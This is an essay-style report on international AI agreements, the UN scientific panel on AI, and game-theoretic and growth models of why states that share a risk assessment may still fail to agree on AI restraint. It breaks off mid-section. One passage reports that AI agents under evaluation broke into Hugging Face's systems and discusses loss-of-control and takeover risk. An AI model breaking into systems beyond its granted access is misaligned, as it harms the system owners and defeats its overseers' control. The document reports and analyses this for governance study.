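# Disputes over who gains and who pays in AI agreements, when the risks are agreed

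## AI agreements, scientific panels and two kinds of dispute

In international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), governments, sometimes together with companies, state what they will do about a technology that a few firms build and people in nearly every country use. Several agreements appeared in the autumn of 2026, and they require little of the governments behind them. One possible explanation is scientific uncertainty: governments won't accept burdensome rules when nobody knows how dangerous the most capable systems will become. Another is that governments may agree on the danger but still disagree over who gets access to the technology, who pays for restricting it, and who ends up with the computing power and the profits. A third possibility is that governments want a deal but don't trust one another to keep it.

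### What the agreements ask for

The most demanding proposals would limit frontier development, meaning work on the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Governments could slow, cap or pause that work, and "restraint" here means any of these. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of earlier proposals, recommends a conditional treaty on AI safety. Governments have come nowhere near adopting one. The closest text is a declaration led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, which 22 countries adopted on 21 September 2026. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, the signatories hold that AI must remain under human control. They also want to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a system crosses a capability threshold, though convening states falls far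 short of stopping a training run.

Deals on access and capacity-building transfer resources to countries that do not build frontier systems. Capacity-building means help with skills, infrastructure, data and institutions, so that a country can use, adapt and govern AI. It is intended mainly for the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, whose interests in AI differ). WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that the UN's capacity-building effort now consists of a network of 27 centres of excellence across five regions and a proposal from Secretary-General António Guterres for a global fund.

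Other agreements are general declarations. Signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl, affirm a common responsibility for safe AI and observe that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Two weeks later, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres called on states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. The organisers sought common principles, not a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*. Declarations can still have economic consequences. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that French President Emmanuel Macron told the same summit that 18 heads of state and government had signed a Paris Call for AI Security, and that accepting its principles should be a condition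 of market access, which would put countries that refuse to sign at a disadvantage.

A limit on frontier development burdens the firms and countries at the frontier most, while an access deal burdens whoever supplies the chips, models or money. A declaration without conditions burdens almost nobody, so the fact that governments produce declarations easily is poor evidence about what blocks other AI agreements.

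### The idea of a scientific panel

If uncertainty is the trouble, the remedy is a body that all governments trust to tell them what is known. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) sketched an early version for AI, a "Commission on Frontier AI" that would bring experts together to build scientific consensus. It was modelled on the IPCC and the bodies that assess biodiversity and ozone depletion. It would assess topics including the dangerous uses of advanced systems and the distribution of benefits.

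Governments now work from different and often conflicting evidence, much of it from the developers. Supporters of scientific panels reason that giving every government the same assessment would bring their estimates of the risk closer together, which would bring their negotiating positions closer and make an agreement possible. Much depends on whether closer estimates lead to closer positions, and supporters differ in how strongly they claim this. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, who call shared scientific understanding a "precondition for progress" on climate change and biodiversity. This means it is necessary for agreement but doesn't guarantee it. Guterres went further in a United Nations press release (2026), urging leaders to use the shared evidence to act together without delay. That appeal makes most sense if a lack of shared evidence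 was what held them back.

An AI panel modelled on the IPCC would also inherit its procedures. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes how the IPCC's working groups meet repeatedly, settle differences by reasoned agreement instead of voting, and give policymakers a short summary of each assessment. They have finished six assessments in 37 years, which is too slow for AI. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) liked the IPCC model but saw a weakness in it, because consensus gives leverage to governments that prefer low estimates of risk. An AI panel would face the same pressure, as well as pressure from developers' commercial interests.

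### The UN panel and its first report

The UN's version is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which passed without a vote, according to the Assembly's voting record. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), forty members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may be a UN employee, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first two are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. According to the Inquirer, Guterres said that the forty were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed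 by three UN bodies. The members include two from the United States, two from China, and one each from Russia and Iran.

The panel must give the Assembly one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, and it may add thematic briefs. Its mandate covers only the non-military domain. That is a large omission for the study of rivalry between states, since Bengio himself says a widening gap in AI would determine military power, among other things. The Assembly can reconsider the whole arrangement at its eighty-second session.

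The same resolution set up a separate forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Bengio explained why the two bodies are separate at the launch of the panel's first report. According to the United Nations transcript of the briefing (a machine transcription, not an official record), he distinguished truth from preferences and said that mixing them distorts the truth, citing the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. The panel assesses the facts, and no UN body reviews or approves its findings. Governments can discuss their preferences in the Dialogue.

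The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, about three months after its first meeting, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The panel finds that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them, that a few companies in a few countries control frontier development, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. Policymakers therefore face what the members call an evidence dilemma, because they need evidence before making consequential decisions but it may arrive too late to act on.

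The members say they cannot draw confident conclusions about whether productivity gains in single tasks will add up across an economy, how labour markets will change, how far AI raises the risk of deliberately created pandemics, or whether existing governance instruments work. The first two questions concern who will gain and who will lose, so the uncertainty affects disputes over who gains and who pays as well as assessments of the dangers.

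The report represents a "broad consensus" of the forty members, and no member has to endorse every point. Ressa called it the minimum level of concern on which all of them agree. She also said that the differences between nations had not been the hardest part, which is encouraging for the idea of a panel. But agreeing on a minimum is much less than sharing a risk assessment, in which the parties assign roughly the same probabilities to the same outcomes. At the launch, Bengio described several plausible paths, from an early plateau to runaway acceleration, and declined to choose among them. In September, as The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reported, he distinguished what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolation. Long-term forecasts of danger depend almost entirely on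 that disputed extrapolation.

The governments that met at Bletchley, in Britain, commissioned a series of reports separate from the UN's assessment. The latest is *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). It covers only general-purpose AI and assesses its capabilities, risks and safety, whereas the UN panel also assesses opportunities. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) each nominated an adviser, and more than 100 experts contributed. Bengio leads this assessment too, at least three other members of the UN panel are also authors, and the UN panel cites the report on the evidence dilemma. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent assessments would be.

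### Telling the two kinds of dispute apart

A factual dispute is about what is true or what will happen, and evidence could in principle settle it. A distributional dispute is about who receives the benefits or bears the costs, and it can continue when all parties accept the same facts. The test is whether the parties would still disagree if they all assigned the same probabilities to the same outcomes.

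In a hypothetical case, two states both believe that a pause would lower the chance of a serious AI accident by 8 percentage points. An accident would cost each of them 100, so the pause is worth 8 to each. It would also cost the leading state 12 in lost business and the trailing state 1. The trailing state wants the pause because it would gain 7 overall (8 − 1), and the leading state refuses because it would lose 4 (8 − 12). They disagree despite holding identical beliefs, so the dispute is distributional. A side payment (money, technology or another concession that wins a party's acceptance) could end it. If the trailing state gave the leading state 5, the leading state would gain 1 overall and the trailing state would gain 2.

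In general, state *i* gains Δp × Lᵢ − cᵢ from the pause, where Δp is the reduction in risk, Lᵢ is the state's loss if an accident happens, and cᵢ is its cost of pausing. Factual disputes are mostly about Δp. Distributional disputes arise because L and c differ from state to state.

Whether the states would still disagree if they shared the same probabilities depends on what those probabilities are, so the test has to specify them. In the same example, if both states believed that the pause lowers the risk by 20 points instead of 8, it would be worth 20 to each and both would sign, ending the dispute without any change in the division of costs. Conversely, a panel that persuaded both states to lower their estimate from 20 points to 8 would create a distributional dispute.

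Three real questions show how the test works in practice.

**Can people keep AI agents under control?** An agent is a system that plans and acts on its own, using whatever tools it has. In the summer of 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's first thematic brief deals with that breach. The United Nations press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the finding that halting this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control agents today, let alone more capable ones. The panel's members do not predict a severe loss of control, but they do not treat their uncertainty as a sign of safety. This dispute is factual, because evidence about whether safeguards hold once agents understand them and plan around them would bear directly on it. Parties who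 agreed on the probabilities would have nothing left to argue about on this point, though they might still disagree about how much risk to accept.

Whether a poor country should receive subsidised chips is partly a factual question. Chips may do little good without skills, data and institutions, as the panel's own examples suggest. AI screening for diabetic eye disease, for instance, saved patients' sight in India, where a care network already existed to treat them. But even if all parties accept the same forecast of what the chips would achieve, they can still disagree about whether it is fair for the supplier to pay while the recipient gains, and about who else should contribute.

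**Should a pause freeze present rankings?** Two governments that agree on every estimate of the danger can still disagree about a pause, because a pause that stops everyone where they stand preserves the leader's advantage. The stakes are large because the United States alone has about three quarters of the computing power in the biggest known AI clusters. Each government cares partly about relative gains, meaning what it gains compared with its rival, and a better estimate of accident risk does not change those. A pause only at the frontier, with followers free to catch up, would divide the burden quite differently for what might be the same reduction in risk. The dispute is distributional, but its size depends on a forecast. Bengio pointed out that if capabilities level off soon, other countries will reach the plateau quickly, and that if growth stays exponential, the gap will probably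 widen. A government that expects a plateau therefore expects to give up less of its future lead, or its future chance of one, than a government that does not.

### Where the line blurs

The panel's authority rests on its claim to a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate". Bradley McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, rejects that claim. He argues that how states should build computing capacity, attract private investment and govern AI are "fundamentally political" questions. They remain political even if the panel promises to weigh evidence without optimism or pessimism, because somebody has to decide what counts as an opportunity and what counts as a risk. He sees the panel as following a long UN habit of treating the spread of AI as inevitable and a country's exclusion from the AI economy as the problem. If the problem is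 concentration, rapid adoption through the same few suppliers makes it worse, and a global fund that relies on those suppliers' contributions could deepen the dependence it is meant to reduce.

Some of this criticism is misplaced. McNeil complains that the panel fails to recommend reforms that would redistribute control over compute and data, but under resolution 79/325 the panel may not prescribe anything. He also presents the fund as the panel's proposed response, but the members credit the idea to the Secretary-General and add only that such financing "may help". A finding such as a country's share of the world's computing power is right or wrong regardless of the politics of whoever asked for it.

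His argument is stronger on the choice of questions. The members write that proactive investment in underserved languages "is needed" and that a UN-based platform is "one promising option" for talks between developers and governments. These statements are mild, but they are still judgments about what ought to happen. The choice of questions also affects the test itself, which requires the parties to assign the same probabilities to the same outcomes, because someone must write the list of outcomes. If it includes "more clinics use AI" but leaves out "the country cannot switch cloud provider", governments may agree on every listed probability and discover their real disagreement only when the negotiations start.

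Parties also choose which factual claims to make, and a government that would lose from a pause has reason to call the risk small. The workshop participants in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* expected the same of developers. A dispute that sounds factual may therefore be about who gains and who loses, and outsiders hear only what the parties choose to assert.

### What it would take to call an obstacle binding

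People blame the lack of agreement on uncertainty, distribution or commitment, and all three problems may be real. It is more useful to ask which one is binding, meaning that removing it alone would let an agreement go through. A scientific panel is meant to remove uncertainty. A distribution problem calls for a different division of gains and costs, through side payments or a different treaty. A commitment problem arises when a party cannot credibly promise to keep a deal later, even if every party wants it now, and its remedies include inspection and penalties.

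Under this definition, two obstacles can block a treaty without either being binding. In the example of the two states and the pause, if the leader also expects the other side to cheat in secret, which would wipe out the benefit, a side payment of 5 no longer brings the leader in. Inspectors without the payment don't bring it in either, because even an honest pause leaves it 4 worse off. Each obstacle is enough to block the treaty, so anyone who removes only one will see no result and may wrongly conclude that it never mattered.

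The main obstacle may also differ from one agreement to another. A one-off delivery of chips requires little trust in anyone's future conduct, while a pause requires a great deal. Creating the UN panel was an attempt to remove uncertainty about the risks without changing the other obstacles. If governments shared a risk assessment and a treaty still failed, something other than that uncertainty must have blocked it. Events since July 2026 don't show this, because the panel has given governments only a minimal shared assessment and its own members still disagree about where the evidence leads.

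## Bargaining models of parties who agree on the risk but not on the treaty

No AI negotiation has yet started from a shared risk assessment, but modelers can assume one. Political scientists and economists have built several models in which all parties hold the same beliefs and still fail to sign a treaty, or sign late and get less than they could have. Most of these models concern trade, arms control or pollution, and their conclusions depend on assumptions that may not hold for AI.

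### Two treaties that both states prefer to none

In the earlier example, the leading state lost from a pause, so it had a reason to refuse. Agreement can also fail when every state would gain from it. For example, a leader and a follower with identical beliefs about the risk might have to choose between two treaties. A freeze holds each state at its present capability. Equal caps set one ceiling for both, so the follower can catch up. The numbers are invented and cover everything a state cares about, including safety, income and standing.

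| | Leader | Follower | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Freeze at present capability | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Equal caps | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Both states prefer either a freeze or equal caps to no treaty, but the leader wants the freeze and the follower wants equal caps. More research on the risk won't resolve this dispute because they already agree about the risk.

In 1991, Stephen Krasner made this argument about global communications, where he argued that states mostly disagreed over which point on the Pareto frontier to choose. The frontier is the set of agreements in which no state can do better without another doing worse, and both treaties in the table lie on it. Every country gains from rules that stop radio transmitters interfering with one another, for example, but a frequency that goes to one country is lost to its neighbours. Many scholars at the time instead explained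 failed cooperation as a kind of market failure, in which all states could do better but each had a reason to cheat.

In his account, power decided the outcomes. States created common rules for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where no state could settle matters alone, and changed those rules as power shifted. They created none for radio broadcasting or for observing the earth from satellites, where power was lopsided and states disagreed on basic principles. If AI resembles broadcasting and satellite observation, there will probably be no treaty, even though one could benefit everybody.

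### Why a lasting treaty is worth holding out for

Krasner treated disputes over terms and disputes over cheating as alternatives. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objected that nearly every treaty involves both, because states must choose a deal before they can enforce it. In his model, two states first choose between two deals. Each holds out for the deal it prefers until one gives in, and both are worse off without an agreement while they wait. Each must then keep deciding whether to honour the deal.

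In the illustration, either state gains 3 by winning the dispute (6 instead of 3 for the leader, 5 instead of 2 for the follower). Suppose each round of delay lowers both states' payoffs by 0.3. Holding out for another round is then worthwhile whenever the other side's chance of conceding in that round exceeds 10%, since 0.3 is a tenth of 3.

In Fearon's equilibrium with delay, each state is indifferent between waiting and conceding. Here each concedes with a probability of about 10% a round, so on average the standoff lasts about five rounds and each side loses 1.5 points. The leader wins half the time, so it can expect 4.5 points from the eventual treaty. Subtracting the 1.5 lost to delay leaves 3, the same as it would have had by accepting equal caps on the first day. The same calculation leaves the follower with 2. Together they lose 3 of the 8 points available, although neither has misjudged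 the danger.

If the treaty will last twice as long, every figure in the table doubles, but a side still loses only 0.3 for each round of delay. Winning is now worth 6, holding out is worthwhile at any chance above 5%, and the average standoff lasts ten rounds. Fearon's main result was that a longer horizon can prolong bargaining in this way. Earlier scholars had argued that a long "shadow of the future" helps states cooperate, because a state that expects to deal with its rival for decades has more to lose from retaliation. Fearon accepted this for the second phase, but showed that a long horizon also gives states more reason to fight over the terms in the first phase. In one of his numerical examples, leaders who discount the future by 10% a year reach agreement within a year about 63% of the time, even in the slowest equilibrium. With a discount rate of 5%, his formula gives about 39%.

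Governments should find it easier to agree on a short AI treaty, such as a one-year pause, than on a permanent ceiling, because less depends on the terms. A renewable pause would lose this advantage if everyone expected the first terms to be kept at each renewal.

The model allows only two deals, a serious limitation that Fearon acknowledged, since real caps could be set at almost any level. When bargainers can propose any split and know each other's payoffs, standard models predict immediate agreement. Delay can return if each side is unsure how much waiting harms the other, because a side can then hold out to prove that it can withstand the wait, but some models of that kind also predict quick agreement. Damaging standoffs are therefore possible, depending on the details, although Tingley also found that repeated interaction can lower what the parties achieve together.

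Fearon's main historical case is the early Cold War. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, wrote in June 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and concluded that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. He thought the arms race was costly, but that his side could sustain it longer and get better terms later. A government that expects to be further ahead in AI next year could reason the same way, and so could a follower that expects to catch up. If both are confident that their bargaining position will improve, both will wait.

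Fearon also concluded that in such standoffs, the state with less to lose from having no agreement tends to get its preferred terms, because it can hold out longer. In talks among many states, he concluded, a state that holds out also risks the others signing without it. A treaty restraining frontier AI development could go ahead without most countries, but not without the ones that build the systems, so those countries can hold out with little risk of being excluded.

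### What a side payment changes

A side payment of 1.5 can end the dispute over which treaty to adopt. Under the freeze the leader pays the follower, and under equal caps the follower pays the leader. Either way, the leader ends up with 4.5 and the follower with 3.5. These amounts equal their expected payoffs from the standoff before losses from delay, so settling immediately saves each of them 1.5.

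The leader can defend a payment of 1.5 as the midpoint between the two treaties. The follower can reply that a payment of 2 under the freeze would give each state 4, an equal share. Both arguments are reasonable, and the states are now disputing the size of the payment instead of the choice of treaty. This is still progress, because payments can be adjusted in smaller steps than a choice between two treaties allows, and Fearon's standoff depends partly on how few options the states have.

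Precedent can help settle the remaining dispute. Fearon suggested that repeated negotiation within a standing institution produces customary divisions that later negotiators can use. Governments have no such custom for AI restraint.

### Why states may misreport what they know

The illustration assumed that both states knew what each treaty would achieve. In practice they would have to find out, and they would hold some of the evidence themselves. Morrow (1994), in *Modeling the forms of international cooperation*, studied how this need for information interacts with disputes over distribution. His main conclusion was that the two problems interfere with each other, and that an arrangement for cooperation can successfully address one but not both.

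To see how that can happen, suppose in the same example that one of the treaties suits the actual risk better, and that choosing it adds 2 to each state's payoff. The leader's laboratories run tests that point to equal caps. If the leader reports this honestly, it gets 5 (3 + 2). If it claims that the tests support the freeze and the follower believes it, the leader gets 6. The follower has a similar incentive to lie, because if its own evidence favours the freeze, it gets 4 by reporting honestly and 5 by making a false report that is believed. Each state knows that the other has this incentive and discounts its reports, so the evidence goes unused.

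If choosing correctly added 4 points instead of 2, the leader would get 7 by telling the truth and 6 by lying. In this example, states share what they know when getting the facts right is worth more than the 3 points at stake in the choice of treaty. States can learn less from each other when they have more to win or lose from the terms.

A side payment agreed in advance could remove the leader's reason to mislead, since its only reason to prefer one treaty would then be that it was the correct choice. But the states would first have to settle the payment, and any scheme that compensates states for their losses gives each a reason to exaggerate them.

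A scientific panel avoids part of this problem. Governments do not approve the UN panel's findings, so none can simply write its preferred treaty into the assessment. The panel can also draw on published research without asking any government what it knows. It is more exposed to the problem when the evidence is private, such as developers' internal tests of unreleased systems.

If Morrow is right, the panel should expect selective disclosure on questions that determine who must concede, and more candour on problems that everyone wants solved, such as how to stop an agent from breaking out of a test environment. More experts would not prevent selective disclosure, but independent testing might, because its results would not pass through an interested party.

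Whether a treaty follows may also be too crude a test of a panel. *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, an article on the influence of expert communities, argues that analysts who treat cooperation as a yes-or-no matter overlook distribution and the joint gains an agreement leaves unrealised. The same scientific finding could strengthen the case for a treaty and also shift its terms towards one side.

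### When learning makes agreement harder

Accurate, shared knowledge can also hinder a treaty. Kolstad and Ulph's *Learning and international environmental agreements* (2008) describes two opposing views. Young argued in 1994 that a "veil of uncertainty" helps states agree, because their positions harden once they know who will win and lose. Cooper suggested in 1989 that countries will act together only after science has largely resolved the uncertainty.

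For example, three states consider a treaty that will give two of them a gain of 5 each and the third a loss of 1. Behind the veil, no state knows whether it will be the loser, so each expects to gain 3 on average, and all three sign. If a study identifies the loser beforehand, that state refuses, even though the total gain is still 9.

Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, modelled three countries that have the same prospects before the facts emerge. The countries know the total benefit but not how it will be divided. All three join the agreement if they decide before learning the facts, but either two or none join if they decide afterwards. Na and Shin concluded that better scientific information may make society worse off in such circumstances.

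The result depends heavily on those assumptions. In the small example, the two winners could keep the loser in by paying it 1 each, leaving them with 4 each and the loser with 1. The number of countries matters too. Kolstad and Ulph pointed out that under the solution method Na and Shin used, no coalition can exceed three members, so full participation was possible only because the model had three countries. Fujita, in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, extended the model to any number of countries and found that the timing of negotiations made no significant difference. But Finus and Pintassilgo, who also extended it, noted that later papers had confirmed the negative conclusion about learning.

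The assumption that countries start out alike seems wrong for AI restraint. The states that build frontier systems already know that a freeze would affect them differently from everyone else, so little uncertainty remains about how it would affect each side. There is more uncertainty about the wider economic gains, which the UN panel cannot yet forecast with confidence. A forecast that identified the losing countries could make a broad agreement harder unless the winners were willing to compensate them.

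Uncertainty about a danger that all countries share works differently from uncertainty about distribution. Kolstad (2003) separated the two in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, calling the first "systematic". Kolstad and Ulph model the systematic kind. Each of *N* countries either pollutes or abates. Polluting is worth 1 to the country that does it, and each polluter imposes damage of γ on every country, including itself, where γ lies between 1/*N* and 1. Acting alone, each country pollutes because its gain exceeds the damage it does to itself, although all would be better off if nobody polluted.

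Members of a treaty abate only if there are at least 1/γ of them, because a smaller group would lose more by abating than it gained. The stable treaty has the smallest whole number of members that meets this condition. At that size, the rest would stop abating if one member left, so nobody leaves. In a larger treaty, a member could leave and still benefit from the others' restraint. Greater damage makes the stable treaty smaller, because fewer members are enough to make abatement worthwhile.

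Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten countries and γ is equally likely to be 0.22 or 0.52. The model's formulas then give a world total of 0 if every country abates, and −27 on average if none does.

| When countries learn the damage | Treaty members | Expected world total |
|---|---|---|
| After all decisions | 3 | −18.9 |
| Before deciding whether to join | 5 if damage is low, 2 if high | −19.8 |
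| After joining, before deciding whether to pollute | 2 | −22.8 |

Learning before joining raises average membership from 3 to 3.5 but slightly lowers the world total, because the coalition is smallest when the damage is greatest. Learning between the two decisions does worst in this example. Kolstad and Ulph also found that, with this timing, a second, larger coalition can be stable if low damage is likely enough, and it does better than either alternative. The probability of low damage would have to be about 83% in this example.

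These losses arise partly because the choice in the model is all-or-nothing, so a member that receives worse news cannot respond by abating more. If governments could tighten a cap as the evidence of danger grew, learning might well help. Dellink and Finus (2009) described a related model by Ulph in which the effect of learning depends on the expected level and the variance of the damage.

Knowledge is more likely to help when it reveals a joint gain that nobody had recognised. Fearon gave the ozone and Mediterranean pollution agreements as cases where new scientific consensus may have made possible deals that leaders had not thought worthwhile. A higher shared estimate of what the pause would achieve had the same effect in the earlier example.

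Whether the parties stop also depends on the kind of risk they face. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that compete to scale up a dangerous technology. In its baseline model, the danger ends when the firms stop, and a uniformly higher risk always shortens the race. In a variant, the danger persists at whatever level of technology they have reached, so the firms are restrained by how much the risk grows as they continue. A severe but constant risk cannot stop this race, and a uniformly higher risk prolongs it, because the firms have less of a future left to protect. If governments behave like these firms, two of them could share a very grim assessment and still keep going. A panel would have to tell them both how dangerous the present situation is and how much danger the next step adds.

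### Gains measured against a rival

So far each state has cared only about its own payoff. Joseph Grieco's influential 1988 article drew attention to relative gains. A state may reject a deal that benefits it because its rival would benefit more. In the leader and follower example, suppose each state subtracts half a point from its payoff for every point by which the other gains more. The freeze gives the follower 2 and the leader 6, so the follower subtracts 2 and is left with 0. If it gave the gap any more weight, it would refuse the freeze.

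An even split of 4 each would remove the problem, no matter how much the states cared about the gap. In 1991, Duncan Snidal asked why states can't divide the gains so that neither pulls ahead. Grieco replied that states do sometimes receive unequal gains, and that it was implausible to expect them to routinely bargain the problem away. Fearon thought this left the question open. If states fail to balance the gains because they can't agree on terms, then the relative-gains problem can block an agreement only when there is also a bargaining problem.

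He did allow that states that dislike risk and don't know who will gain more from a deal might reject every division of the expected gains. That could matter for AI, where the value of a given level of capability is hard to forecast. The uncertainty blocking a treaty would then be about future power, so a better estimate of accident risk would not remove it.

Fearon also asked why a state should mind its rival's gains. His answer was that the rival may later use its new strength to threaten the state or extract concessions, and cannot credibly promise not to. This makes relative gains a commitment problem, and he listed Robert Powell's 1991 work among the formal analyses of such cases. To show a relative-gains problem, a researcher must find leaders who fear that a particular disadvantage will lead to military danger or economic extortion. A government that worries only about the future income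 of its own technology firms is bargaining for a better deal. Fearon found little evidence of a relative-gains problem in Grieco's study of trade talks between the United States and Europe. AI is a more plausible candidate, given the military importance that Bengio attaches to a widening gap, but researchers still have to show this from what governments say and do.

### A treaty that neither side can promise to keep

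A commitment problem can arise even when the parties agree on the facts and the shares. Suppose the leader and follower hold the same beliefs and have settled on 4 each. Either could still gain by signing and then secretly training a more capable system. If each expects the other to do so, neither has a reason to sign.

Fearon's model gives an exact condition for a treaty to survive this temptation. A state keeps a deal worth *z* a year if

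*r*Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *z*)]

where *r* is the rate at which it discounts the future, Δ is the time before the other side detects cheating and responds, *a* is the yearly gain from undetected cheating, and *c* is the yearly cost once both sides have abandoned the deal. Take a discount rate of 10%, a deal worth 0.5 to each state and a cost of 1 after collapse. If cheating brings in 10 a year, the treaty holds as long as the other side responds within about a year and a half. If it brings in 50, the limit falls to less than four months.

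A treaty that divides the gains unevenly is harder to enforce, because the state that receives less has less to lose by cheating. With a cheating gain of 10, a state that receives only 0.25 from the treaty is deterred only if a response would come within about 1.2 years. A fairer split can therefore partly make up for slower inspection.

All this assumes that the injured state can still retaliate. Fearon noted that in civil wars, a single betrayal by the faction that gains power can destroy or permanently weaken its opponents, which makes the threat of later punishment useless. A secret training run would have the same effect if it gave its owner a decisive and lasting lead. Even the commitment problem therefore depends partly on forecasts of whether AI could provide such a lead.

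Inspection can itself create a commitment problem. The Soviet Union rejected on-site inspection because it did not believe American promises that inspectors wouldn't spy. The two governments made progress where they could check compliance without entering each other's territory. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 covered atmospheric tests, which each side could detect easily, and reconnaissance satellites later allowed them to bargain over limits on missiles.

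However, stated objections are not always the real ones, and a government that sincerely distrusts its rival may also have no interest in the deal. Fearon noted that American military objections to monitoring the first missile agreement were often cover for disliking its terms. In the 1950s, most US officials doubted that they could verify disarmament, but they also believed that an arms build-up would serve American security better.

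States that expect a treaty to be unenforceable have no reason to bargain seriously over its terms, so serious talks tend to take place only where enforcement looks manageable. In those talks, the visible obstacle will usually be disagreement over who gives way. Studies of trade and financial negotiations have found this pattern, with governments arguing over who should bear the costs and seldom over cheating. Fearon warned that this evidence cannot show that distribution is a greater obstacle than enforcement, because it omits the cases where distrust prevented any serious negotiation.

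Where enforcement looks hopeless, Fearon expected vague agreements, talks about how to make monitoring possible, or no talks at all. The AI declarations of autumn 2026 fit that prediction, especially the call by Finland, Norway and others for an institution that could enable verification. They also fit the other explanations, since a government that doubts the danger or dislikes the likely terms may prefer a vague text too. Fearon suggested testing his explanation by following the issue over time, including periods without negotiations, and asking whether leaders believe they are giving up large benefits because they cannot enforce a deal. If they do, we would expect them to be working hard on ways to monitor one.

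## Economic models of who bears the cost of restraint

In bargaining models, the modeler chooses the payoffs, so the models can show how a leader and a follower fail to agree on a treaty, but not why restraint costs one country more than another. In economic models of growth under the threat of catastrophe, that cost depends on how much a country already has and how much the dangerous technology would add.

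### How much risk each state should accept

Let *V* be the value of a state's future without a risky advance in AI, *G* what the advance would add if it went well, and *p* the probability, on which all states agree, that the advance destroys everything. If the state forgoes the advance it has *V*. If it proceeds, it has *V* + *G* with probability 1 − *p* and nothing otherwise. Proceeding is better when

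(1 − *p*)(*V* + *G*) > *V*

which rearranges to

*p* < *G* / (*V* + *G*)

The right-hand side is the highest risk the state should accept. The table applies it to three invented states.

| State | *V* | *G* | Highest acceptable risk | Net gain from proceeding at 3% risk | At 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 100 | 5 | 4.8% | 1.85 | −5.50 |
| Poor, with full access to the gains | 20 | 5 | 20% | 4.25 | 2.50 |
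| Poor, shut out of the gains | 20 | 0.5 | 2.4% | −0.12 | −1.55 |

At a risk of 10%, only the poor state with access would proceed. At 3%, the rich state would too, but the excluded state would still want restraint. All three would proceed below 2.4% and none would above 20%, so a shared estimate ends the dispute only if it falls outside the range between 2.4% and 20%.

Actual estimates often fall inside that range. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, reports that the median researcher in a large survey put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5–10%, and that the average answer was 15–20%. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build as fast and as easily as they can. At a risk that high, none of the three states should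 proceed. The estimates concern somewhat different events and are too far apart to count as a shared risk assessment.

The two poor states differ only in whether the gains reach them, so a country's attitude to restraint depends partly on what others offer it. A promise to share the benefits of the advance makes an excluded country less willing to hold it back. At 3% risk, the country would change sides if its gain rose from 0.5 to about 0.62. A leader who wants support for racing ahead could therefore win it by offering a small increase in that gain. To win support for a pause, the leader would have to offer something that the pause doesn't take away, such as money or the use of existing systems.

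The example assumes that the advance is worth as much to a poor state as to a rich one. If each state instead gained 5% of what it already had, every state's threshold would be 4.8%. The formula also leaves out who makes the decision. At 3% the rich state goes ahead and exposes the excluded state to a risk it doesn't want. A poor state that would accept 10% usually can't build the technology itself, so its view matters only if a treaty needs its signature.

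### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The most influential treatment of the trade-off looks at humanity as a whole. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that runs a powerful AI for *T* years. Consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, reaching *c*₀e^(*gT*), and humanity survives with probability e^(−*δT*), where *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction. Running the AI for longer is worthwhile as long as

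*δ* × *v*(*c*) ≤ *g*, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / [*u*′(*c*) × *c*]

Here *u*(*c*) is the utility of a year with consumption *c*, *u*′(*c*) is the extra utility from a little more consumption, and death has a utility of zero. The term *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6. Society should stop the AI when *v* reaches *g*/*δ*.

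Jones sets *g* at 10%, against the 2% a year that the United States has averaged for 150 years. He tries two values of *δ*, which he describes as made up. If the yearly risk is 2%, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is already below 6, so society should never switch the AI on. If the risk is 1%, the ratio is 10, and society should keep going until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption. How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

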